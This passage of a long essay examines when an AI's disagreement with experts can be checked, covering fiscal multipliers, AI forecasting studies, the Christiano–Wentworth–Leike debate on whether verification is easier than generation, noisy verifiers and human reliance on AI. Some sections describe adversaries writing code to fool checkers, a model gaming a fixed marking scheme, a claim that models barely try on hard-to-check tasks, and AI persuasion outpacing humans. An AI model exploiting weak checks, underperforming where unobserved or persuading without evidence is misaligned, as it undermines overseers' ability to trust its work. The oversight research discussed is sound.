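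| 10 °C | 5 litres | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 litres | 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 15 litres | 20 °C |

The indoor temperature doesn't vary with the amount of fuel, so someone who saw only the last two columns might conclude that heating does nothing. They could also forecast the indoor temperature perfectly by always predicting 20 °C. The mistake would become obvious only if the thermostat broke. For example, if the heating burned 12 litres when it was 0 °C outside, the house would reach 24 °C.

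Suppose the government spends an extra $100 billion, which would raise national output by $150 billion if interest rates stayed the same. The central bank expects this to cause inflation, so it raises interest rates enough to lower output by $150 billion. Output doesn't change, so the data seem to show that neither government spending nor interest rates affect it. As oddacious notes in *A hand on the thermostat*, the better the Fed does its job, the weaker the remaining correlation.

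Real central banks don't offset everything, but the problem is still serious. In *Identification in Macroeconomics*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2017) give the example of 2008, when the Fed cut interest rates sharply because it saw a severe downturn coming. A simple comparison of interest rates and output would suggest that the cuts made the economy shrink.

### Too few wars

Economists therefore look for policy changes that were not a response to the economy, such as those caused by wars. They use these changes to estimate the fiscal multiplier, the change in national output for each extra dollar of government spending. A multiplier of 1.5 means an extra dollar raises output by $1.50. If the multiplier is below 1, public spending displaces some private spending.

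Robert Barro and Charles Redlick estimated a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.7 from American military spending. Nearly all their information came from the two world wars and the Korean War. Without those wars, their margin of error covered every remotely plausible value. Wartime patriotism may also have inflated the estimate by making people work more, while rationing would have lowered it by holding back private spending. Economists disagree about which effect was stronger.

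Peacetime episodes have similar problems. American industrial production fell by a third between May 1937 and May 1938. Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Fed for forcing banks to hold larger reserves. But the government had also tightened its budget sharply, and there were many strikes that year. Economists can't rerun 1937 with only one of these changes to isolate its effect.

### When people adapt to the policy

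People also change their behaviour once they understand a policy. Suppose unemployment equals 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. If people expect 2% inflation and the central bank produces 6%, unemployment falls to 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 3%. Once people expect 6%, they ask for higher wages to match, and unemployment goes back to 5%. To get it down to 3% again, the central bank would need 10% inflation, and then 14% once people expected 10%.

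Friedman warned in 1968 that the link between high inflation and low unemployment would break down if governments tried to use it. *Friedman 1968 at 50* (Cochrane, 2018) describes how it did. In the 1970s America had high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a pattern in past data may disappear when policy changes, because people will change what they expect and do. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

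Doctors have this problem less, since a patient's blood vessels don't react differently because a hospital has adopted a new guideline. But the critique doesn't mean every economic pattern will change. The relationship between wages and the labour market that Bernanke and Blanchard estimated from pre-pandemic data still held during the pandemic.

### From California to the whole country

Nakamura and Steinsson are fairly optimistic about natural experiments, in which events outside researchers' control change a policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. These experiments work best when the effect is immediate. In February 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, and the monthly swings in the inflation-adjusted exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark became more than four times as large. It is hard to think of anything else that changed so abruptly that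 month. Researchers can also measure how interest rates move in the 30 minutes around a Fed announcement. But they learn much less about output over the following year, because the surprises in these announcements are small and many other things affect output in the meantime.

Comparing regions gives economists much more data. When the US increases military spending, California gets far more of the money than Illinois because it has more weapons factories. Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that an extra dollar spent in California relative to Illinois raises California's output by about $1.50 relative to Illinois's. Other regional studies tend to find multipliers between 1.5 and 2.0. In Nakamura and Steinsson's review, the more credible estimates for the US as a whole are between 0.5 and 1.0.

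Both ranges could be right. Suppose California and Illinois were the whole country, and the central bank responded to the extra spending by raising interest rates for both.

| Billions of dollars | California | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra government spending | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Effect of the spending on output | +15 | 0 | +15 |
| Effect of higher interest rates | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Change in output | +10 | −5 | +5 |

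California gains $15 billion relative to Illinois, so the regional multiplier is 1.5. But national output rises by only $5 billion, so the national multiplier is 0.5. Comparing the two states removes everything that affects both equally, including interest rates and the federal taxes that pay for the spending. Chodorow-Reich, an economist at Harvard, argues that spillovers between states are usually small enough to ignore. That makes the regional estimate more trustworthy, but it still doesn't measure the national multiplier.

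The regional figures can still rule out some theories. Two textbook models predict regional multipliers below 1, so they don't fit the evidence. Another model, from Nakamura and Steinsson, does fit. In that model, the national multiplier can be large when interest rates are near zero and the central bank doesn't raise them. The fit is useful indirect evidence, but other models might fit the regional figures too.

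Government spending may have no single multiplier. According to Nakamura and Steinsson, its effect depends on how long people expect the spending to last, how the government pays for it and how many workers are idle.

### How well AI forecasts the economy

Most published work on AI in macroeconomics is about forecasting. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parts of real forecasters, and the models' forecasts were often more accurate than the humans'. But tests on past data can mislead, because a model's training data may include what happened next. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) found that ChatGPT matched existing methods when they told it to forecast inflation as if from an earlier date. When they asked it to forecast inflation figures that nobody knew yet, its answers were mostly inaccurate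 and out of date.

The best live test so far gave better results. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models with web search estimate 16 American economic indicators shortly before their official release. Over about six months, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists, and the other three were somewhat worse. The models were generally better than the consensus on production and housing, but most were worse on inflation. All four are now old, so current models may do better.

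Zhao and colleagues also examined when departing from the consensus improves a forecast. Suppose the official figure always turns out to be 1 point above or below the consensus, and an AI guesses the direction correctly 60% of the time. The consensus has an average squared error of 1. If the AI moves 0.2 points away from the consensus, its error falls to 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96. If it moves a full point away, its error rises to 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 2² = 1.6. In a later test, which lasted only two months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made large departures, got the direction right only 38% of the time and did worse than the consensus. A team of agents using the same model made smaller departures, got the direction right 54% of the time and did slightly better than the consensus.

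An AI's forecast can also depend on the role it is asked to play. Stevanović asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast the inflation of 2021 as either an experienced economist or a young one, and they predicted higher inflation in the experienced role. He assumes that any information about 2021 in the models' training data affected both roles equally, so it can't explain the difference. That may be wrong, because the training data could include reports that older people saw the inflation coming.

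### If an AI disagreed about government spending

Suppose an AI claimed that an extra dollar of government spending raises American output by two dollars, about twice the top of the usual range of national estimates. Economists would first need to know what the AI assumed about interest rates, taxes and the number of idle workers. Depending on those assumptions, the claim could be compatible with the estimates it seemed to contradict.

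A good forecasting record would be only weak support, as the heating example shows, and it might not last. *LGB+* (2026), which compares forecasting methods, found that most models that did well before the pandemic did poorly after it, while most that had done badly improved. Professional forecasters did well in both periods, except on inflation.

It would help more if the AI also predicted the steps in between. The critics of 2021 expected wages to rise first and push up prices. Economists could check that prediction about wages separately from the forecast of high inflation, and it turned out to be mostly wrong. An AI could similarly predict which regions, industries and prices would respond to new spending, and explain how its predictions differ from those of rival theories.

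The government could also take the AI's advice and spend the money. That would provide only one more episode, and the effects of the spending would be hard to separate from everything else that happened that year. If the Fed believed the AI's forecast, it might raise interest rates to prevent inflation. Output might then hardly change, even if the AI was right about what the spending would do if interest rates stayed the same.

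## What makes a claim easier to check than to find

Mathematicians waited 87 years for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, then could check it in an afternoon. By contrast, an AI can produce a figure for the fiscal multiplier in seconds, but economists might argue for decades about whether it is right. Some AI researchers think checking is easier than finding in almost every field. Others think it only seems that way because people mostly work on problems whose answers they can check.

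### Papers, smartphones and football

The argument began with the question of whether people could safely leave research to AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, had argued that people couldn't verify the most important work these systems might do. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, called this clearly overconfident. In computer science, he wrote, even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea they couldn't have come up with. Inventing general relativity was much harder than confirming that it explains what physicists observe. A buyer can test a computer chip by running programs on it, without knowing how to make one. Christiano had less objective evidence about fields like philosophy, but thought that recognising good ideas was obviously easier than producing them there too.

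Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the same case with more everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He noted that football crowds can tell who is winning, though few spectators could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers can judge their staff's performance in far less time than the staff spend working; otherwise, promotions would be more or less random.

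Leike's best example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers separately, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. Leike calls this incredibly high, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The 12 hours of review clearly raised agreement above chance, though not by much. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both committees can miss the same mistake.

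Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't judge them without laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market. Code that might be malicious is also hard to check, because nobody should run it to see what happens. Rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

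He also argues that if research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a researcher who solved a problem could never convince anyone else, and everyone would have to solve it again. Science works better than that. But scientists are mostly trying to be right and can often run experiments, so the success of science is weaker evidence that people can check claims from a source nobody trusts in a field where nobody can experiment.

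### A program that stops

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the theory of P and NP has misled people, because NP leaves out questions whose answers are hard to check. People make a similar selection in daily life when they hire others for work they can judge and watch sports they can follow. A list like Leike's would therefore look much the same even if the answers to most problems were very hard to check.

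Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello", but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

It can be very hard to tell whether even a short program will ever stop. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop only if it found one. It would never stop, but to know that, you have to know the theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

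The proof that no general method can determine whether a program halts takes only a few lines. Suppose a program called Tester could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs Tester on its own code, then runs forever if Tester's output is "halts" and halts if the output is "runs forever". Tester would be wrong about Contrary, so Tester cannot exist.

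This shows that checking can be harder than finding, but not that it usually is. The comparison is uneven because the writer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle any program it is given.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that the main difference between him and Christiano is that Christiano believes verifying solutions is generally easy. Some readers thought this misdescribed Christiano. A commenter on the post doubted that complexity theory was very relevant, arguing that choosing the fridge that best suits your long-term values isn't in NP because it isn't a formally stated problem.

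### Sending back an unclear answer

Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to accept every case it receives. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. To check one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you would need very precise instruments, and you might have to decide what "tall" means for a heap of grains. But you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get a baffling one, you can ask for one that obviously halts.

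A related objection is that Wentworth's example leaves out the proof. The theory of NP compares finding an answer with checking an answer that comes with a certificate. Someone who writes a program that halts usually knows why it halts, for example because it has no loops, and could give that reason to whoever checks the program.

Factors are a certificate of this kind, and they save a lot of work even for small numbers. Someone looking for a factor of 1,022,117 by trying each prime in turn, starting from 2, would not find one until the 169th prime, 1,009. Checking that 1,009 times 1,013 equals 1,022,117 takes only one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly as the numbers get longer.

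These replies rebut the halting example as an argument about delegating work, provided the checker can tolerate rejecting good answers along with bad ones. They help less when an AI disagrees with experts. In mathematics, asking for a clearer version often works, as the five-page solution to 3SUM shows. A doctor who sends back a complicated rule for giving vasopressin might get a simpler rule, but it would still be a claim about what happens to patients. The AI can't attach a proof, because the evidence doesn't exist until somebody runs a trial. If experts rejected every claim that came without an easy proof, they would reject most true claims about medicine.

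### Flaws that people can confirm

Wentworth thinks the halting example matters most when someone is trying to deceive the checker. "This code has no security holes" is a claim about every possible input. An adversary can search for code that gets past both the checker's tests and the checker's sense of what looks obvious.

Christiano agreed that this makes checking harder, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere while a defender has to guard everything. But he thought the same principle could solve the problem. Finding a hole in a large program is difficult, but confirming one is easy once somebody points to it, so people could use other AI systems to look for holes. He challenged Wentworth to show him a security hole that was hard to confirm even after somebody had described it. Leike (2023) gave the same example in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that a bug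 is much easier to confirm if you know which line to look at and which input makes it fail.

Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so their absence from the record is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately misleading code, and at juries. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a valid objection. But juries can go wrong for other reasons, so the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues is better evidence for his point. People who read both sides of an argument in that experiment still did only slightly better than guessing.

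Christiano had looked at some entries from one of those contests and thought that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. He also pointed out that if some flaws were impossible to confirm, one would expect others to take an hour or a hundred hours to confirm, and people could look for those. In software, they can even show that a flaw is real by using it to break into the system.

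A mathematical error fits both Christiano's and Wentworth's views. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood described a map on which Kempe's method fails. The flaw was easy to confirm once Heawood had found it, as Christiano would expect. But Wentworth's point also holds, because for eleven years an observer could have listed Kempe's proof among the successes of mathematical checking.

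We can estimate how much checkers miss by planting errors and counting how many they find. Leike suggested adding a flaw to a real answer and seeing whether people find it with and without an AI's help. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors in a program, along with 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has caught 80% of them, so the program had about 50 and about ten remain. But planted errors may be easier to find. A member of Leike's audience also worried that an AI checker might learn to spot signs of tampering rather than the error itself.

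Christiano seems to be right about single flaws, at least in fields where somebody can demonstrate the flaw. But confirming and fixing flaws one by one never proves that none are left. That may be good enough for a company deciding whether to use some code, much as an auditor can discourage most fraud without catching all of it, but a single remaining flaw can invalidate a theorem. In nutrition, an objection is often as hard to confirm as the original claim. For example, a critic can point out that the meat-eaters in a survey may have been unusually healthy, but nobody can look up whether they were.

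### How well language models check

Measurements on language models mostly support the idea that checking is easier than finding, with some large exceptions. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time to solve 80 recent mathematics competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and judged 58% of the steps correct. The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps.

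The table gives results for five of the models, worked out from two combined scores that Pandit and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct steps it accepted | Faulty steps it caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weakest models approved almost everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a claim about all inputs but proved it for only one. A fairly strong open model accepted the step, while the human markers noticed the gap. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at marking them, so checking a solution may require some of the skill needed to find one.

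When the three models that had written the solutions marked their own work, each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is only weak evidence that checking is easier, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right can also judge about 60% correctly by approving every step without reading it. The figures for GPT-5 are more convincing, because a model can't catch 79% of the errors while accepting 94% of the correct steps without reading them.

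Longer reasoning helped more than combining several quick judgements. It raised the score of gpt-oss-120B, a medium-sized open model, from 61 to 75 out of 100. For a smaller model in the same family, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference.

Models also recognise facts they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer when asked directly but still accepted the old one as true.

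GPT 5.4 performed similarly on real basketball scores from around 2013. It could give the right score for about half the games, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. So if Alice and Bob disagree about a score, they can ask the model about each answer separately. If Alice is right, the model will accept only her score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only Bob's 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both scores or neither, so Alice and Bob know to look the game up.

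This kind of checking depends on memory. The model can recognise a score because the score was probably in its training data. A conclusion that contradicts the experts may not be in that data, and if the experts are wrong, the data probably contains their mistake.

Checking can be easier than finding in matters of taste too. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had small models write several stories and pick the best one. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, usually judged the chosen story better than a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

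Training a model on such judgements was harder. With a fixed marking scheme, the model's marks climbed almost to the maximum while its stories showed no consistent improvement. A check that works well at first can stop working once a model has trained against it. The researchers got better results by having the model compare stories in pairs and by adding a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers then preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

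### Five conditions for an easy check

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, has tried to describe the tasks where checking is easy. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the answer.
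- The check can rank answers, rather than only pass or fail them.

One puzzle that meets all five is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Anyone can measure the outer hexagon, and a slightly smaller one is a slightly better answer. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes answers and keeps the best, has worked on problems like this.

For other tasks, checking an answer is little or no easier than finding it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some ideas are far harder to check than to propose. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can suggest in a second but which would take years to test.

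People can sometimes make later checks easy by doing work in advance. A programmer who has written good tests, for example, can use them to check any number of programs. When an AI disagrees with experts, there is no agreed answer to check against, but researchers can do something similar by choosing their methods and the outcomes they will measure before a trial.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The second claim is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task wasn't solvable. Wei cites the benchmarks that AI has already mastered as evidence, but he adds that tests that are hard to mark rarely become popular, which is the same kind of selection that Wentworth complained about.

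The law still fits the past year fairly well. AI has settled famous problems in mathematics, where software can check a proof, but progress has been slower where nobody has a good check. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He didn't really know why. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

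The conditions don't all matter equally. An AI found the Jacobian counterexample even though it meets the first four but probably not the fifth, since a map that narrowly fails may not be close to one that works.

If Wei is broadly right, experts have two reasons for caution about an AI's unusual claim in nutrition or economics. They can't easily check the claim, and the AI's developers couldn't easily check its earlier answers in that field either, so its training there was probably worse.

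### What a noisy check costs

Many checks are useful but imperfect. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) calculated what happens when someone generates many candidates and keeps the one that scores best on an unreliable check.

Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its score. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and let ρ be the correlation between them, where 1 means that the score is perfect and 0 that it is worthless. If both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and are jointly normal, then

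G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is the part of the quality that has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest P tells us nothing about its Z, which is zero on average. So the expected quality of the chosen candidate is ρ times the highest score we expect to see. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is exactly half what a perfect check would give.

| Number of candidates | Gain with a perfect check | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
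|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

A noisy check on 1,000 candidates does about as well as a perfect check on twelve. Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for a better check, because each tenfold increase improves the result less than the one before.

The winner's score also exaggerates its benefit. Suppose an AI proposes 100 treatment rules whose true effects on mortality have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the correlation between scores and true effects is 0.5, the best-scoring rule will look about 2.5 points better than average, but its expected true advantage is only 1.25 points. The exaggeration grows with the number of rules the AI tries before reporting one.

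The formula can fail badly when the distributions aren't normal. Reddy M and Karmakar tested it on short programs, where running a program gives a perfect check. With 4,096 candidates, a noisy checker that correlated with the truth at about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the gain from a perfect checker. In a smaller experiment, adding more candidates eventually made the noisy checker's choices worse. With 2,048 candidates, the program it chose passed about 10% of the test cases, while the perfect checker's choice passed 83%.

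The formula can also underestimate the gain. When language models judged real code, their scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the truth, but using them to choose among 32 candidates achieved 74% of the gain from perfect selection. The scores were inaccurate, but they were fairly good at placing the best programs near the top, which is all this kind of selection needs.

These experiments also bear on Wentworth's worry about adversaries. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong code to fool the judge, most of the code was right. But among 32 honest attempts at a problem, the most overrated one scored on average 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. So someone who generates enough honest candidates and keeps whichever one looks best may, without intending any deception, choose one that wrongly passes the check.

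### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the cases by what it takes to check them. The effort rises sharply between the chess ending and septic shock. Claims about every case appear both before and after that rise, but the rules of chess determine the answer completely, so a checker doesn't have to wait for anything to happen. For septic shock, diet and government spending, some of the evidence has to come from events that other causes also affect. Some of the amounts in the table are the illustrative estimates from earlier sections.

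| Case | Certificate | Time | Cost | Noise | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Three formulas and two inputs with the same output | Seconds by computer, an afternoon by hand | Almost nothing | None | Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial |
| 3SUM and matrix multiplication | Proofs, with Lean versions of the main results | Hours for the shortest explanations, days or weeks for the long proofs | Specialists' time and some computing | Very little | Complexity theorists; programmers can rerun the Lean checks |
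| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 45%, written proofs for the rest | Minutes or hours per formal statement, about a week per written paper | About 17,700 expert hours | Low for Lean, though some code misses the main theorem; higher for written proofs | Specialists in each field, sometimes only a handful |
| Two bishops against a knight | A table of up to 537 million positions | One pass through the table by computer | Computing time and a correct program for the rules | None in a full check; spot checks can miss an error | Any competent programmer |
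| Septic shock | None; a randomised trial has to supply the evidence | A year or more | About 7,100 patients to detect a three-point fall in deaths | Moderate: chance, and doctors who ignore the advice | Large groups of hospitals |
| Saturated fat and protein | None for disease; feeding trials for cholesterol | Weeks for cholesterol, years or decades for disease | About 132,000 people to detect a 7% fall in heart attacks and strokes | High: people misreport what they eat and abandon diets | Governments and very large research programmes |
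| Inflation and government spending | None | A year or two for a forecast; no clear end for a cause | No experiment is available at national scale | Very high: central banks react, and other things change at the same time | Economists with public data, who still disagree |

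## Which disagreements people accept

Mathematicians accepted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within days, while doctors treated the vasopressin rule as an idea to test. The seven cases are too few to show whether people accept an AI's disagreement with experts only when they can check it, because only the vasopressin rule clearly contradicted experts in a field where claims can't be checked quickly. Experiments on how people respond to AI give better evidence, but their results are mixed.

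### How a novice can judge an expert

Experts who can't follow an AI's reasoning are in the position of a layperson listening to two specialists who disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether the layperson can ever have good reasons to believe one specialist over the other. He rejected John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, and listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

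Several of these methods work badly when one of the specialists is an AI. Goldman suggested that a novice who can't judge the arguments can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. But he warned against relying on quick, smooth answers, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing more. A language model can answer almost any objection in seconds, whether or not its position is right.

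Counting supporters helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose an adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and a novice starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. One endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent adviser with the same record raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second adviser only repeats the first, the figure stays at 67%. If the advisers are two AI systems trained on much of the same text, the figure is probably between 67% and 80%.

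On bias, Goldman cites a comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. AI companies also have a financial interest in their models being right.

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence, but a novice needs some way to know which past answers were right. He therefore separated esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A driver who could never have diagnosed a fault can see that the car now starts. There are so many possible repairs that a mechanic who keeps picking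 the right one is unlikely to be guessing.

Once somebody publishes a good certificate for a claim, the claim becomes exoteric, or nearly so. The vasopressin rule could become exoteric after a large trial, but a claim about what caused the inflation of 2021 might never become exoteric.

### Physicists who corrected their own answers

Physics provides a clear example of experts deferring to an AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 of them right.

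Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the specialists' solutions. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. The specialists could recheck their own calculations and find the mistake, so they didn't have to trust the AI.

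Astra was also wrong in some disagreements. In a second test, without web access, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible. The specialists could settle those disagreements in the same way.

Chandra and colleagues had asked for problems whose answers were easy to verify, so the test was very unlikely to produce a disagreement that nobody could settle. On questions without such answers, they trust human judgement. They write that AI agents asked to suggest new problems concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, and that physicists must still choose the direction of research. They may well be right, but they base this view on their own experience and conversations, and acknowledge that they can't quantify it.

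Experts also sided with AI in a larger review. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that an OpenAI model had apparently got wrong on every attempt. In three sets drawn from textbooks, exams and similar sources, they found the model at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In the rest, the fault lay in the question, the answer key or the marking.

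Many of these cases were not real disagreements. On a question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the marking software gave the model zero. The physicists also reviewed only answers marked wrong, so they could not catch a question on which the model and the key had the same wrong answer.

### Explanations that people can check

An AI often explains its answer, but the explanation may not help anyone judge the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. The paper compares 29 experimental tasks, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

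In 24 of the tasks, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. For example, it might list the factors that most influenced a prediction about whether a prisoner would reoffend. People and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these tasks, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, for instance by quoting a passage that contained it, and people and the AI did better together than either did alone in all five.

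The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, apparently already knowing the experiments' results. The split would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations before seeing those results.

Their argument also implies that an inaccurate AI can be useful if its correct answers are easy to recognise. Suppose a person identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI identifies only 10%, but the person can always tell from the AI's explanations when it is right. The person can accept those answers and identify 80% of the remaining images alone, getting 82% right overall.

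Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by changing how hard it was to check an answer. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

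In the small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the route as without it. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, the route helped them reject wrong suggestions because tracing a line was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") were harder to follow and helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more money for being right.

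These results support Fok and Weld, but they don't show that people accept only what they can check. Among people who saw no route, those with harder mazes accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, and tended to take its word when checking was too much work.

### Radiologists and AI predictions

Professionals can make the opposite mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information the AI lacked, such as a patient's history, did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

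Giving an AI's prediction too little weight can change how a patient is treated. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 6, making them 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. If the radiologist gives the prediction half its proper weight, the odds rise only by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and the chance is 38%. A doctor who treats patients only when the chance is above 50% would then send this patient home.

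The other mistake leads people to overvalue agreement. If the radiologist and the AI both react to the same faint shadow, the AI's prediction adds little to what the radiologist already knew.

The radiologists may have been more sceptical than the people solving mazes because they had trained for years, had their own opinions and were used to being responsible for the result. Explanations do not reliably help. Fok and Weld list a 2023 study of sepsis treatment among the cases where explanations failed. Doctors in that study could see which measurements had influenced the AI's advice.

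Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. A hospital that did this would accept some of the AI's diagnoses without anyone checking them individually. It could justify this by the AI's record, because biopsies and later scans eventually show which diagnoses were right.

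### Persuasion without proof

The strongest evidence against the claim that people accept only what they can check comes from a study of political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade others of positions on British policy. Each persuader exchanged text messages with one person, typically for about 14 minutes. The table shows how far listeners moved towards the persuader's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about something neutral.

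| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Of the people who opposed a position before talking to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional canvasser.

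The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

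So people readily change their minds without proof. But these AIs argued for positions the researchers had assigned, not conclusions they had reached themselves, and they could presumably have argued the other side. Their success is not evidence that the positions were right.

Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had almost disappeared. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

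### Changing one mind and changing a field

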